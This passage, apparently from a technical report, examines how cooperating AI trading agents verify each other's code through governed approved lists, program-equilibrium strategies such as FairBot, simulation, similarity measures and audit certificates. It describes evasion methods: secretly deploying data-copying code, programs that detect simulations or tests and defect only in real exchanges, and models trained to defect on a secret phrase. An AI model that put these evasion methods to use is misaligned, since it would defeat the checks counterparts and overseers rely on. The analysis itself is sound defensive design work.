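The members can also vote to change the constitution if it allows this. Suppose approving code takes two-thirds of the votes but changing the constitution takes only a majority. The six owners could first vote to lower the two-thirds requirement and then approve their defector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for chips that enforce agreed rules, also allows an update to change who must approve later updates. Changing the voting rules should therefore be at least as hard as making any change those rules restrict.

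Removed code can also return to the list by accident. If most of the nodes fail at once, the members can restart the service from a single saved copy of the ledger, which may lack the latest entries. If a removal is among the missing entries, the removed version will be approved again. The restarted service has a new identity key, so agents that see the new key know to check the list again.

### One key, several signers or a delay

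Dstack keeps its lists in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain whose records anyone can read. Each application has a contract containing the hashes of its permitted versions (Zhou, Wang and Yin, *Dstack*, 2025). When the application starts, a separate key service checks its attestation and looks for its hash in the contract. If the hash isn't there, the service withholds the keys to the application's stored data. Trading agents could read a contract like this to decide which counterparts to accept.

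Only the contract's owner can add or remove hashes. The wallet that created the contract is the first owner, but it can transfer ownership. Phala, which develops dstack, describes several arrangements in its documentation.

If a single key controls the list, its holder can change it immediately. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes this as suitable for development and testing. For real deployments, it recommends a multi-signature wallet and suggests five to seven signers from at least two organisations, at least two-thirds of whom must sign before the list changes.

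It also recommends a timelock, a contract that holds each approved change for a fixed period, with a delay of 24 to 72 hours. A change then goes through these steps:

1. Somebody drafts the change and submits it to the wallet.
2. The required number of signers approve it.
3. The change enters a public queue and waits.
4. When the delay ends, anyone can put the change into effect.

Because Phala's customers have to collect signatures, an urgent fix takes them minutes to hours instead of seconds, even without a timelock. With a timelock, removing a dangerous version takes just as long as adding a new one. Nobody can skip the wait in an emergency, which Phala says is intentional.

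The signers see only a hash. Phala warns that the wallet software it describes doesn't check what the hash refers to, so one typing error could authorise the wrong program. Signers have to compare the hash with the release themselves.

Requiring several signatures also doesn't guarantee that anyone else will learn of a change. In *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin describe a "stealthy deployer attack", in which the owner of a trusted application secretly installs a version that copies its users' data, then installs another to remove the evidence. They point out that requiring more signatures wouldn't solve this, because outsiders still couldn't see the upgrade. Their protocol requires every change of authorisation to start on the blockchain.

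In the dataset exchange, A's owner could list a defector for ten minutes, collect several datasets and then delete the entry. The blockchain would still record both changes, so B's owner could find out what happened, but couldn't get the dataset back.

An application's owner controls its contract, but according to Phala, the company operates a separate, shared contract that lists the approved operating system images. Even if ten rival owners jointly controlled the list of trading programs, they would still depend on Phala's choice of operating systems. The contracts' own code can also change, because each contract has a fixed address that forwards requests to replaceable code. Whoever can replace that code can rewrite the rules for editing the list.

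### A committee of machines

TeeDAO (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives many of these decisions to a committee of TEEs. The prototype combines Intel's SGX and TDX with CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. A committee of 3t + 1 machines should keep working correctly if attackers control up to t of them, so a committee of seven can tolerate two. The machines jointly store their membership, their rules and the hash of the code they may run.

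The committee removes a compromised machine in four steps:

1. One machine acts as leader and compares each member's hardware with the manufacturers' lists of vulnerable versions. Members can also accuse one another, using signed messages as evidence. If an accusation proves false, the accuser becomes a suspect.
2. The leader proposes a removal and attaches the evidence.
3. The other members check the evidence themselves and decide together whether to accept the proposal.
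4. After a removal, the remaining members replace their shares of the committee's secrets, which makes the removed machine's share useless.

A repaired machine can rejoin after the members check its attestation. In tests, a mixed committee of seven took about 5.5 seconds to remove a machine, and a committee of 31 TDX machines took about 36 seconds. The machines were on a fast data-centre network, so a committee spread around the world would probably be slower.

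The committee can act this quickly because software can easily check whether a manufacturer's list includes a particular hardware version. It is much harder to check whether a new trading program will cooperate. Xu and colleagues explain how to add and remove machines, but not how the committee should judge new code. Trading owners would still need people, or some other test, to judge it.

TeeDAO also gives chip manufacturers some influence over who stays on the committee. For example, if it relied on Intel's default data, it could keep an unpatched TDX machine on the committee for the whole twelve-month grace period.

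### A list that anyone can inspect

Some approved lists have a single editor whose changes are public. One example is Apple's list for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple records each release in a transparency log, an append-only list that outsiders can check for tampering.

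Such logs often use a tree of hashes, as CCF's ledger does. With four entries whose hashes are d₁ to d₄, the top of the tree is

root = H(H(d₁, d₂), H(d₃, d₄)).

The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains the third entry, it supplies d₄ and H(d₁, d₂), which let anyone who has the entry recompute the root. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier signed root could detect the change.

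Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, checking that the log is consistent and downloading the software. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also rules out loading extra software at runtime to give its staff more access, which would let the company bypass the list.

Outsiders may not be able to inspect a release before devices start trusting it. Apple says in its terms, reposted on ComputerBase, that it will publish each software image within 90 days of adding it to the log or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The log makes it hard for Apple to hide a release, but a bad release could do harm before anyone examined it.

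Apple could lose customers if researchers find something wrong, whereas A's owner may meet B only once and have no reason to fear being caught later. B's owner could get more protection by refusing any program logged less than seven days ago. This has the same effect as a timelock and doesn't require the editor's agreement, but it helps only if the code is public and somebody examines it during those seven days.

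Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google Cloud, with a similar public record of hardware. Attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. This protects users from one dishonest vendor, but not from a dishonest party who can change the approved list.

### Seven days' notice, seven days' exposure

The systems differ most in how quickly their lists can change and how much warning people get.

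| System | Urgent fix | Notice before a change | Who can revoke | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF, default rules | Once a majority has voted | While the vote is open | A majority of members | Vote against it, or leave |
| Dstack, one key | Immediately | None | The key holder | Leave afterwards |
| Dstack, several signers and a timelock | After signing and the delay | 24 to 72 hours, as recommended | The signers, after the same delay | Leave before it takes effect |
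| TeeDAO | Seconds to remove a machine | Only while members check the proposal | The committee | Reject the proposal, if a member |
| Apple's log | When Apple issues a release | None guaranteed | Apple | Stop using the service |

A longer delay gives owners more time to leave before a bad program joins the list, but also leaves them exposed to known flaws for longer. To compare the two effects in the dataset exchange, suppose B makes ten exchanges a day and its owner needs seven days to notice a change and respond.

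Suppose first that someone with stolen keys adds a defector to the list. Without a timelock, the change takes effect at once. If all of B's counterparts then start using the defector, B gets −1 instead of 2 in each of the next 70 exchanges, a loss of 210. With a seven-day timelock, B's owner sees the change in the queue, keeps trading during the delay and leaves before the change takes effect, which avoids that loss.

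Suppose instead that a researcher publishes a flaw in the current version, and 30% of B's counterparts exploit it. At ten exchanges a day, B loses 3 in each of three exchanges, or 9 a day. The owners could stop the loss by replacing the flawed version, but a seven-day timelock delays the replacement, and B loses 63 in the meantime.

The timelock is therefore worthwhile if there are more than three malicious additions for every ten published flaws (63/210 = 0.3). It should be no longer than owners need to respond. If B's owner could respond within two days, a two-day delay would be enough and would reduce the loss from each flaw from 63 to 18.

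Owners who delay additions but make removals immediate may not avoid this trade-off, because the flawed version would leave the list while its replacement was still in the queue. With no other approved version, B would get 0 instead of 2 for seven days and lose 140, more than the 63 it would have lost by continuing to trade. As before, immediate removal is better only if more than two-thirds of B's counterparts exploit the flaw, or if another safe version is already on the list.

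A removal also has no effect on agents that still use an old copy of the list. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the same problem with licences. If a chip needs a new licence only every three months, it can ignore an update for that long. An agent that downloads the list once a week could keep accepting a removed program for up to seven days.

The public queue can also help attackers. A proposal to remove a version suggests that it has a flaw, and attackers then have seven days to find and exploit that flaw.

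Advance notice of a change helps only owners who can leave before it takes effect. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) proposes an optional timelock so that dissenters can withdraw their funds before an upgrade. In the dataset exchange, there are no funds to withdraw, so an owner leaves by refusing to cooperate with the new program.

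That can be enough to deter a majority. In the earlier example, six of the ten owners each gained 4 by approving a program that defected against the other four. If those four have enough notice to refuse the program in time, they can still trade among themselves and get 3 × 2 = 6 each, instead of 0. Each of the six then gets 5 × 2 = 10, which is 8 less than the 18 they got before the change.

This works only if the four owners can reject a program that is on the shared list. If their agents are coded to accept every entry, the owners have to shut the agents down or agree on another program.

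### Approving code without reading it

A vote offers little protection if the voters don't know what the code does. *Defining DLT Immutability* (Lynham and Goodell, 2025) reports interviews with seven people who run nodes, the computers that maintain a blockchain. All worked in Cosmos, a group of connected blockchains whose participants vote on upgrades. The researchers asked them how often their teams checked an upgrade's code before installing it.

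One operator said they "never" verified upgrades. Another relied on others to verify them because the team didn't understand the code well enough. A third mostly trusted the foundation behind the blockchain. A fourth checked emergency fixes but not larger upgrades. Two others had tried to review code but thought a complete check was practically impossible. The seventh said the team reviewed about 90% of upgrades and wouldn't install one if the developers withheld the code.

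The operators gave practical reasons for not checking. Some developers released the code only hours before an upgrade, and important changes could be hidden in packages the code used. The operator who never checked had contracts with penalties for downtime, so a slow review could cost money. Another doubted that anyone would act on an objection.

Voting and leaving also had problems. One operator recalled a blockchain whose votes lasted two hours, so anyone asleep missed them. Another had never left a blockchain over a disagreement, although leaving was always possible.

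Seven volunteers from one group of blockchains can't show how common these habits are elsewhere. The researchers didn't check what the volunteers said about their own behaviour, and none of the questions concerned TEEs. But the volunteers' reasons would apply to many people who had to approve trading programs.

Adding signers doesn't help much if few of them read the code. Suppose a list has six signers and a change needs four signatures. Each signer independently has a 10% chance of reading the code. Those who read it recognise a defector and refuse to sign, and the rest always sign. The defector gets four signatures unless at least three people read the code, so it succeeds about 98% of the time. Even if all six had to sign, it would succeed 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

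A four-signature rule would be much more effective if a reader could warn the others. A timelock gives that reader time to do so. *They don't care about this* suggests that skilled users could check programs and publish the measurements for everyone else.

Automatic tests can also reduce the work. In the system Stiehle and colleagues propose, each organisation runs its own private tests on a new version before voting. The system then checks that the version it installs is the one they tested. B's owner could privately test whether a proposed program cooperates with B, so A's owner couldn't tailor the program to the tests. However, a program that defects only in rare circumstances could still pass.

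### A list that nobody can change

Owners can also remove the editor. They could agree on a list, include its hash in every agent's attestation and program the agents to reject any other list. With dstack, they could transfer the contract to an address that can't sign anything. Phala warns customers against doing this by mistake because they could never update the application again, but a group of rivals might want that. Nobody could then bribe or pressure an editor into adding a defector, and the owners would need to examine the listed programs only once.

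With a frozen list, the owners also could not remove a program that turned out to be unsafe. If somebody found the missing length check in version 1, attackers could keep exploiting the flaw for as long as others accepted that version. The owners could only abandon the list and agree on a new one. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires operators to phase out vulnerable versions promptly, which is impossible if the list cannot change.

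A frozen list could stop working after a routine firmware update, even if every program on it is flawless, because nobody could add the new measurements. Freezing therefore makes more sense for a trading round that lasts a week than for agents that need to run for years.

A frozen contract also depends on the blockchain that stores it. Lynham and Goodell interviewed an operator who described a vote on Juno, a Cosmos blockchain, to take tokens from one participant's account. They also note that Ethereum split in two after its ledger was rewritten in response to a hack. Dstack has contracts on Ethereum, so enough operators acting together could in principle change even a contract that has no owner, though that would be far harder than persuading four of six signers.

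*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a less drastic option, which is to rule out only some types of updates. Owners making a trade could freeze the short piece of code that compares measurements and sends the dataset, but still allow changes to the code that handles messages. The two parts would need to run in separate TEEs. Otherwise, a flaw like the missing length check, or a dishonest update to the message code, could let somebody overwrite the frozen code.

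## Accepting programs by behaviour or property instead of exact code

If an agent tested what its counterpart's program does, it could accept version 2 without waiting for anyone to add it to a list. Version 2 still delivers the dataset to a cooperative counterpart, so it would pass a test of delivery on the day of its release, and the first owner to upgrade would lose nothing.

B cannot run such a test on a hash alone, so A has to give B something more, such as readable source code, a copy that B can run, or a certificate from somebody who has examined the program. B also needs A's attestation to know that the program tested is the one A runs.

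A careless test of a program's code is worse than requiring an exact match. In an interview with Filan (2026) on the AXRP podcast (*49*), Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in their opponent's code. He thought the winner had contained the right words but defected anyway, like Howard's mutant with a green beard and no generosity.

Researchers have since looked for "robust" tests, which depend on what a program does. Oesterheld told Filan that the word has no formal definition in this field. For example, nobody has settled how to treat a counterpart that cooperates 95% of the time.

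### Proving that the other side cooperates

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it:

```
FairBot(other):
    if there is a proof that other(FairBot) == Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs are text, and any text can be encoded as a number, so a claim about what a program does can be written as a claim about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program does too.

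FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is short. Its response to another FairBot is harder to work out. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he did. They reason that each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so both searches fail and both programs defect.

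In fact, both cooperate. Neither program has to produce a proof before the other can act, because whether a proof exists doesn't depend on anyone having looked for it. The outcome depends on whether the axioms imply that both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this. The theorem is that if the axioms prove "if p is provable, then p is true", they also prove p. Let F₁ and F₂ be two FairBots, perhaps with different code, and let p be the statement that they cooperate with each other.

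1. If p is provable, there is a proof that F₂ cooperates, so F₁ finds it and cooperates. F₂ does the same. So if p is provable, p is true. This follows from the two programs' code, so the axioms can prove it.
2. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove p.
3. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The theorem used in step 2 has a short proof. It uses a sentence s that refers to itself, much as a quine reproduces its own text. The sentence s is "If s is provable, then p."

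- Assume that s is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms can also prove that s is provable. Combining this with s gives a proof of p. By step 1, p is then true.
- That argument has established "if s is provable, then p", which is s itself. So s is provable.
- Since s is provable, the first part of the argument gives a proof of p.

The same theorem can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because the argument still holds with the two actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when CupodBot meets a version of FairBot with a limited search, CupodBot cooperates and the other defects, so in the dataset exchange CupodBot's owner gets −1.

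FairBot can't be run as written, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Its bounded form, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation"), searches only proofs of up to k characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their limits and code differ. A program also needs a higher limit when its opponent's program is longer.

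This removes the problem with updates. Adding a length check changes the details of the proof that version 2 cooperates, but a proof still exists. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove what the argument needs. However, A has to show B the source of everything that could affect its choice, so none of that code can be secret.

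The search is too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10⁴⁰ texts of only 20 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches. Trading owners could similarly find a proof in advance and send it with the program, so that the counterpart only had to check it. Researchers have studied this idea since the 1990s as "proof-carrying code", mostly for simpler properties such as memory safety. The owners would need a new proof for each new pair of programs, but neither would have to wait for a committee.

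### Running the other program

B could also simulate A's program and copy the result. If A's program does the same, however, A simulates B simulating A, and the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adapts strategies for repeated games to one-shot games, and one of his programs solves this problem with a small random chance of stopping:

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
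    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return other(GroundedFairBot)
```

This is a one-shot version of tit-for-tat. When two copies meet, each simulation has a probability ε of cooperating outright. Eventually one does, the program simulating it copies that action, and each earlier program in the chain does the same. Both real programs therefore cooperate with certainty.

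If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations takes 20 runs on average, and fewer than one chain in 100 takes more than 100 runs. Raising ε shortens the chains but increases losses to defectors.

To find the largest ε that still makes cooperation worthwhile, let x be the probability that A cooperates. B runs GroundedFairBot and cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, so A's owner gets

3[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

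This increases with x as long as ε is less than 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A's owner gets 2 whatever A does, so the pair is still an equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the same limit for a game in which every payoff is 1 higher.

Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, its owner loses ε on average and the defector's owner gains 3ε. With ε = 0.05, GroundedFairBot's owner loses 0.05 and the defector's owner gains 0.15, far less than the 2 the defector's owner could get by cooperating.

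GroundedFairBot also responds sensibly to a counterpart that cooperates 95% of the time. It cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525, so the counterpart's owner gets about 1.91 and GroundedFairBot's owner gets about 1.90. DUPOC would defect every time, because it can't prove that the counterpart cooperates.

Simulation is harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by having all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set a maximum depth and gives the programs it simulates a shortened copy, so they stop sooner. The programs then halt with certainty, but for small ε the expected running time is infinite because they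 repeat the same simulations so often. Storing and reusing earlier results makes the expected running time finite.

With a shared sequence, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. Without one, simulation can fail to sustain cooperation, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all three cooperate, but a pirate who runs off with some of the gold can get 14. The others can limit everyone to 9 by hiring lawyers, but only if two pirates do so at the same time.

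Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same across all the simulations any one other program runs. Each of the other two programs' simulations then all show defection with probability 3/4 and all show cooperation otherwise. If the two programs respond to defection by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time, because their random numbers are independent. The defector then gets 10.75 on average, more than 10. If they respond by running off with gold themselves, the defector still gets about 10.66.

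This failure occurs because punishment requires two pirates at once. In the dataset exchange, each agent's action adds a fixed amount to every owner's payoff, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, simulation without shared random numbers can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax value. So their negative result doesn't rule out cooperation between trading agents, even in a larger group.

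B can simulate A's program without understanding it, but B needs a complete copy that it can run on inputs of its choice. A's owner could provide this without revealing the code by using a TEE that runs the copy on B's test inputs and returns the outputs.

The simulated copy must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real exchange. The programs in Cooper and colleagues' design can't distinguish the two, because a shortened random sequence looks just like a full one. A real trading program has more clues, including the clock, its session key and the measurement its hardware reports. The owners would have to keep all of these from the code that makes the choice.

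### When agents use different tests

If one owner chooses proof and another chooses simulation, their agents could end up in the same position as two versions of CliqueBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that this need not happen. It considers four programs:

- DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates.
- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its counterpart's.
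- PrudentBot uses DUPOC's test and also requires a proof that the counterpart would defect, with probability at least θ, against a program that always defects.
- GroundedFairBot usually simulates its counterpart and copies it.

PrudentBot's extra test lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody. Against such a program, PrudentBot's owner gets 3, while DUPOC's owner gets 2.

Any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. For DUPOC and GroundedFairBot, the proof again uses Löb's theorem. Let p be the statement that GroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC. If p is provable, DUPOC cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying DUPOC. So if p is provable, p is true, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of p.

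The condition on θ is necessary because GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. If ε is 0.05, GroundedFairBot defects against that program only 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires 96% would reject it. The original PrudentBot had no θ and required certain defection, so it would reject GroundedFairBot for every positive ε.

The result also assumes unlimited proof searches. With a limit, PrudentBot is less dependable, because it may have to prove that the other program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues explain that such a proof can be longer than the search limit. They leave some cases undecided, and whether the proof fits within the limit in those cases is tied to an open problem in logic.

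CliqueBot still defects against all four, and behavioural tests don't help two CliqueBots that differ by one space either. Filan points out that the two programs behave differently, since each defects against programs that the other accepts. An owner who switches to a behavioural test therefore gains nothing from counterparts that still use exact matching or a list that omits the new program.

### Measuring how similar two programs are

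A looser rule is to cooperate with programs that are similar enough to one's own. Hashes can't measure similarity, so something has to read both programs and report how different they are. This could be a third program inside a TEE that keeps both files secret.

Oesterheld and four co-authors studied such a rule in 2023. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a single number measuring its similarity to the other program and uses that number to choose a probability of cooperating.

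The measure has to detect changes that affect the owners' payoffs. In the dataset exchange, A's owner gets 3y − x when A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. Reducing x by 0.3 gains A's owner 0.3 if y stays the same, so the owner benefits unless y falls by at least 0.1. In general, to remove the benefit of such a reduction, B's probability of cooperating has to fall by at least a third as much as A's.

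Comparing the text of programs easily fails this test. Changing "Cooperate" to "Defect" on one line reduces x from 1 to 0, so y would have to fall by at least 1/3. But that edit changes only 0.01% of a 10,000-line program, while a harmless translation into another programming language would change nearly every line.

Duclaux and colleagues compared two measures of how different two programs are, using eight short programs in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the dataset exchange. The programs included DUPOC, CupodBot and one that always defects. The first measure counted the opponents against which two programs acted differently. The second was an edit distance, based on how many changes would turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

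Each program received only partial information from these measures and formed a belief about which of the eight it faced. It cooperated if it assigned a total probability of at least α to the programs it would normally cooperate with, so a higher α made it more cautious. The researchers then varied the transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed.

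| Caution α | Measure | Lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Edit distance | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

So moderately cautious programs could cooperate with limited information, while programs that required certainty needed the other program's exact identity. These figures assume one answer to the open problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation was still possible at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

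The low figure for edit distance doesn't make it safe for trading. The eight programs were fixed in advance, so nobody could add a defector written to look like DUPOC, but in a trade A's owner could write one. If that defector differed from DUPOC by one word, a program using edit distance might well cooperate with it.

Behavioural distance is harder to fool, but somebody has to choose the test cases. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can change what it does in every situation outside the test set and remain undetected. More tests help only if the program can't recognise them. A program that defects in one situation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and B loses its dataset if the program's owner can make that situation arise in the real exchange.

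### Certificates that a program has a property

The source code can stay secret if someone else examines it and certifies the result. Imamura traces this approach, called property-based attestation, to two works from 2004. Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine that would attest to high-level properties of the programs it ran. Sadeghi and Stüble argued more generally that a relying party cares much more about what a program does than about which file it is.

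Later researchers designed protocols for this. In a 2006 protocol, a trusted third party issued the certificates. A 2008 protocol needed no such party and let a machine prove that its configuration was on a published list without revealing which entry matched. But somebody still had to inspect each entry before it was listed, so for trading agents this would be a more private form of approved list.

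*Attestable Audit*, which Imamura is due to present at a workshop in October 2026, replaces the inspector with a program. If A used it, the procedure would be:

1. A's author gives the source code to a build program in a TEE. Like Kettle, it issues a certificate linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
2. The author gives the same source to an audit program, also in a TEE. The audit program runs its tests and issues a certificate containing the hash of the source, the test settings and the results.
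3. A attests to B in the usual way and shows B both certificates.
4. B checks that A's measurement is the one in the first certificate, and that both certificates refer to the same source and build settings.

B learns the test results without seeing A's source or binary. But B must know what the build and audit programs do, so their code or binaries must be public. B can then compute those programs' measurements and check which program issued each certificate.

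An update needs two new certificates, but nobody has to add its measurement to a list. If B's rule is to accept any program that passes a particular audit, B accepts version 2 as soon as it passes. The first owner to upgrade keeps trading with everyone who uses that rule.

Imamura built a proof of concept for the audit half on Intel's SGX. It checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with the security tool Bandit, and signs the results. He gives no running times but argues that the overhead should be modest, because existing tools can run almost unchanged inside a TEE and an author can reuse one certificate for every copy of the program. Neither check would show whether a program delivers a dataset, so owners trading datasets would have to write that test themselves.

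B also can't tell from the certificate how many audits the author ran, and Imamura warns that a developer could run many and show only the good results. If a defector has a 10% chance of passing a randomised test, an author who runs it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one pass. Imamura recommends that relying parties specify the audit settings they require. For a randomised test, B would also need someone other than A's author to supply the random numbers after the program is final. Otherwise, the author could rerun the test until the program passes, or write a program to pass those particular tests.

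Forgery would do more damage with audits than with an approved list. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can only impersonate a program already on the list if B uses an approved list, but could forge a pass for any defector if B relies on audits. He therefore recommends running the build and audit programs on machines owned by a neutral third party, such as a cloud company. B then relies on that company to keep attackers away from the machines.

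If the manufacturer has to withdraw trust in the audit machine's firmware because of a flaw, the old certificates stop working too. Repeating the audit replaces one of them, but replacing the other requires rebuilding the program. Unless the build is reproducible, the new certificate may not match the copies already running, and their owners would then have to install the new build.

### Which tests work for a large neural network

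All of these tests are easier to apply to a few lines of code than to a large language model.

| Test | What A has to provide | Use with a large neural network | What B relies on besides the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Readable source for everything that affects the choice | Not practical for the network itself | The axioms and the proof checker |
| Simulation | A copy that B can run on its own inputs | Possible, but needs repeated runs | The copy being unable to recognise a simulation |
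| Similarity | Access for whatever does the measuring | Possible, but small changes may matter | The measure and its test cases |
| Audit certificate | Certificates, while the code stays secret | Can report test scores | The audit program and the choice of test |

Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output, though they hope research into how networks work internally will eventually help. Proving things about programs takes considerable work even when they are small. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to formalise a theory whose example programs are a few lines long.

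Simulation is more realistic, because B can run a network without understanding it. The computation required depends on how often one model has to run another. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs, so a single exchange could require running a large model 20 times beforehand. A's owner would also have to hand over the weights or host a copy for B to query. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that Duclaux and colleagues link to undetectable deviations.

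An audit certificate can cover secret weights. Imamura describes a model whose weights are private but whose server software is public. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its attestation. A certificate then links that hash to the model's score on a benchmark. His example benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A trading benchmark could count how often the model delivered the dataset.

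If a model delivered in all of 1,000 independent trials, B could be about 95% confident that it defects less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. The average loss would then be less than 0.01 per exchange. The trials are useful evidence against accidental defection, but they give little evidence about whether the model's owner trained it to defect on a secret phrase.

The proof test becomes practical again if a short piece of fixed code makes the choice, as in the design that keeps the network away from the session key. A's author could prove that this code delivers the dataset to any counterpart that meets the agreed condition. The proof wouldn't need to cover the network, as long as the network can't alter the code or the file. B could check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

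With an audit of the network, by contrast, B mostly has to trust whoever designed the test instead of A's author. The TEE confirms that the audit ran and what its result was. Both owners still have to decide which audit is good enough. If they choose different ones, their agents may refuse to trade even though each program would have passed both.

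## Agreeing on a standard program

Two owners who pick different audits can lose a trade that both programs would have honoured. The exact-copy rule has the simplest form of this problem, because the two owners must load identical files before either can earn anything.

Suppose the two owners don't care which file they use. There are k published variants of CliqueBot, differing only in spacing and comments, and both owners have checked that each variant delivers to its own copies. Two copies of any variant form a program equilibrium, so there are k cooperative equilibria, all worth 2 to each owner. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. The owners' interests agree completely, but they still fail to cooperate if they choose different variants.

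If the owners choose at random among k variants without communicating, B's file matches A's with probability 1/k, so each owner's expected payoff is 2/k. With 20 variants, that is 0.1, instead of the 2 each would get if the files were sure to match.

Choosing at random is itself an equilibrium. If B's owner is equally likely to load any of the 20 files, A's owner expects a payoff of 0.1 from each and has no reason to prefer one. But a small lead for one file upsets this equilibrium. Suppose that in a large population 10% of owners load the first file on an alphabetical list, and the rest spread evenly over the other 19. Loading the first file then yields 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on average, and loading any other yields 2 × 0.9/19 ≈ 0.09. More owners move to the first file, which widens the gap. With k files, any share above 1/k is enough to start this shift, as long as the other owners stay evenly spread.

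### How owners settle on one file

The easiest way for the owners to agree on a program is to talk. In the original dilemma, A's promise to deliver is worthless because A gains by breaking it whatever B believes. But if A's owner promises to load file 7, and B's owner believes the promise and loads file 7 too, A's owner gets 2 by keeping the promise and 0 by loading anything else.

Messages can still cross. If A's owner proposes file 7 while B's owner proposes file 12, and each then adopts the other's proposal, they swap files and still don't match. They could each toss a coin to decide whether to switch. Half the time exactly one of them switches and the files match, so they need two attempts on average, however many variants exist. They could instead load whichever proposed file has the smaller measurement, but both must know that rule beforehand.

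If the owners can't exchange messages, they can look for a choice that stands out. Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't speak to, and 36 said heads while 6 said tails. Two of those people picked at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Among trading programs, the oldest release or the shortest file might stand out.

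Agents may differ in which options stand out to them. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that agents that learn by interacting repeatedly adopt arbitrary and often indecipherable conventions, which can fail when the agents meet humans or agents from a separate training run. Two agents from one company might therefore pick the same file every time but fail to match everyone else's choice.

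Owners can also coordinate by precedent. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), described a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and want to follow it if others do. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back. It would have worked just as well for the other person to ring back. Owners who traded with file 7 last week have a similar reason to load it again today.

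A published default can create a precedent before anyone has traded and outlast a better replacement. In July 2026, a revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools and data, replaced a three-message opening exchange with a single probe. When *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) compared three agent protocols that October, nearly all deployed MCP software still used the old exchange. Three months is too short to show that the old exchange will last, but the case shows that a new default has to displace one already in wide use. Of the three protocols, only MCP checked version claims during the opening exchange. Agents on the other two could begin talking before they discovered that their versions differed, whereas CliqueBot would find a mismatch before it sent anything.

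### Tipping, sponsors and committees

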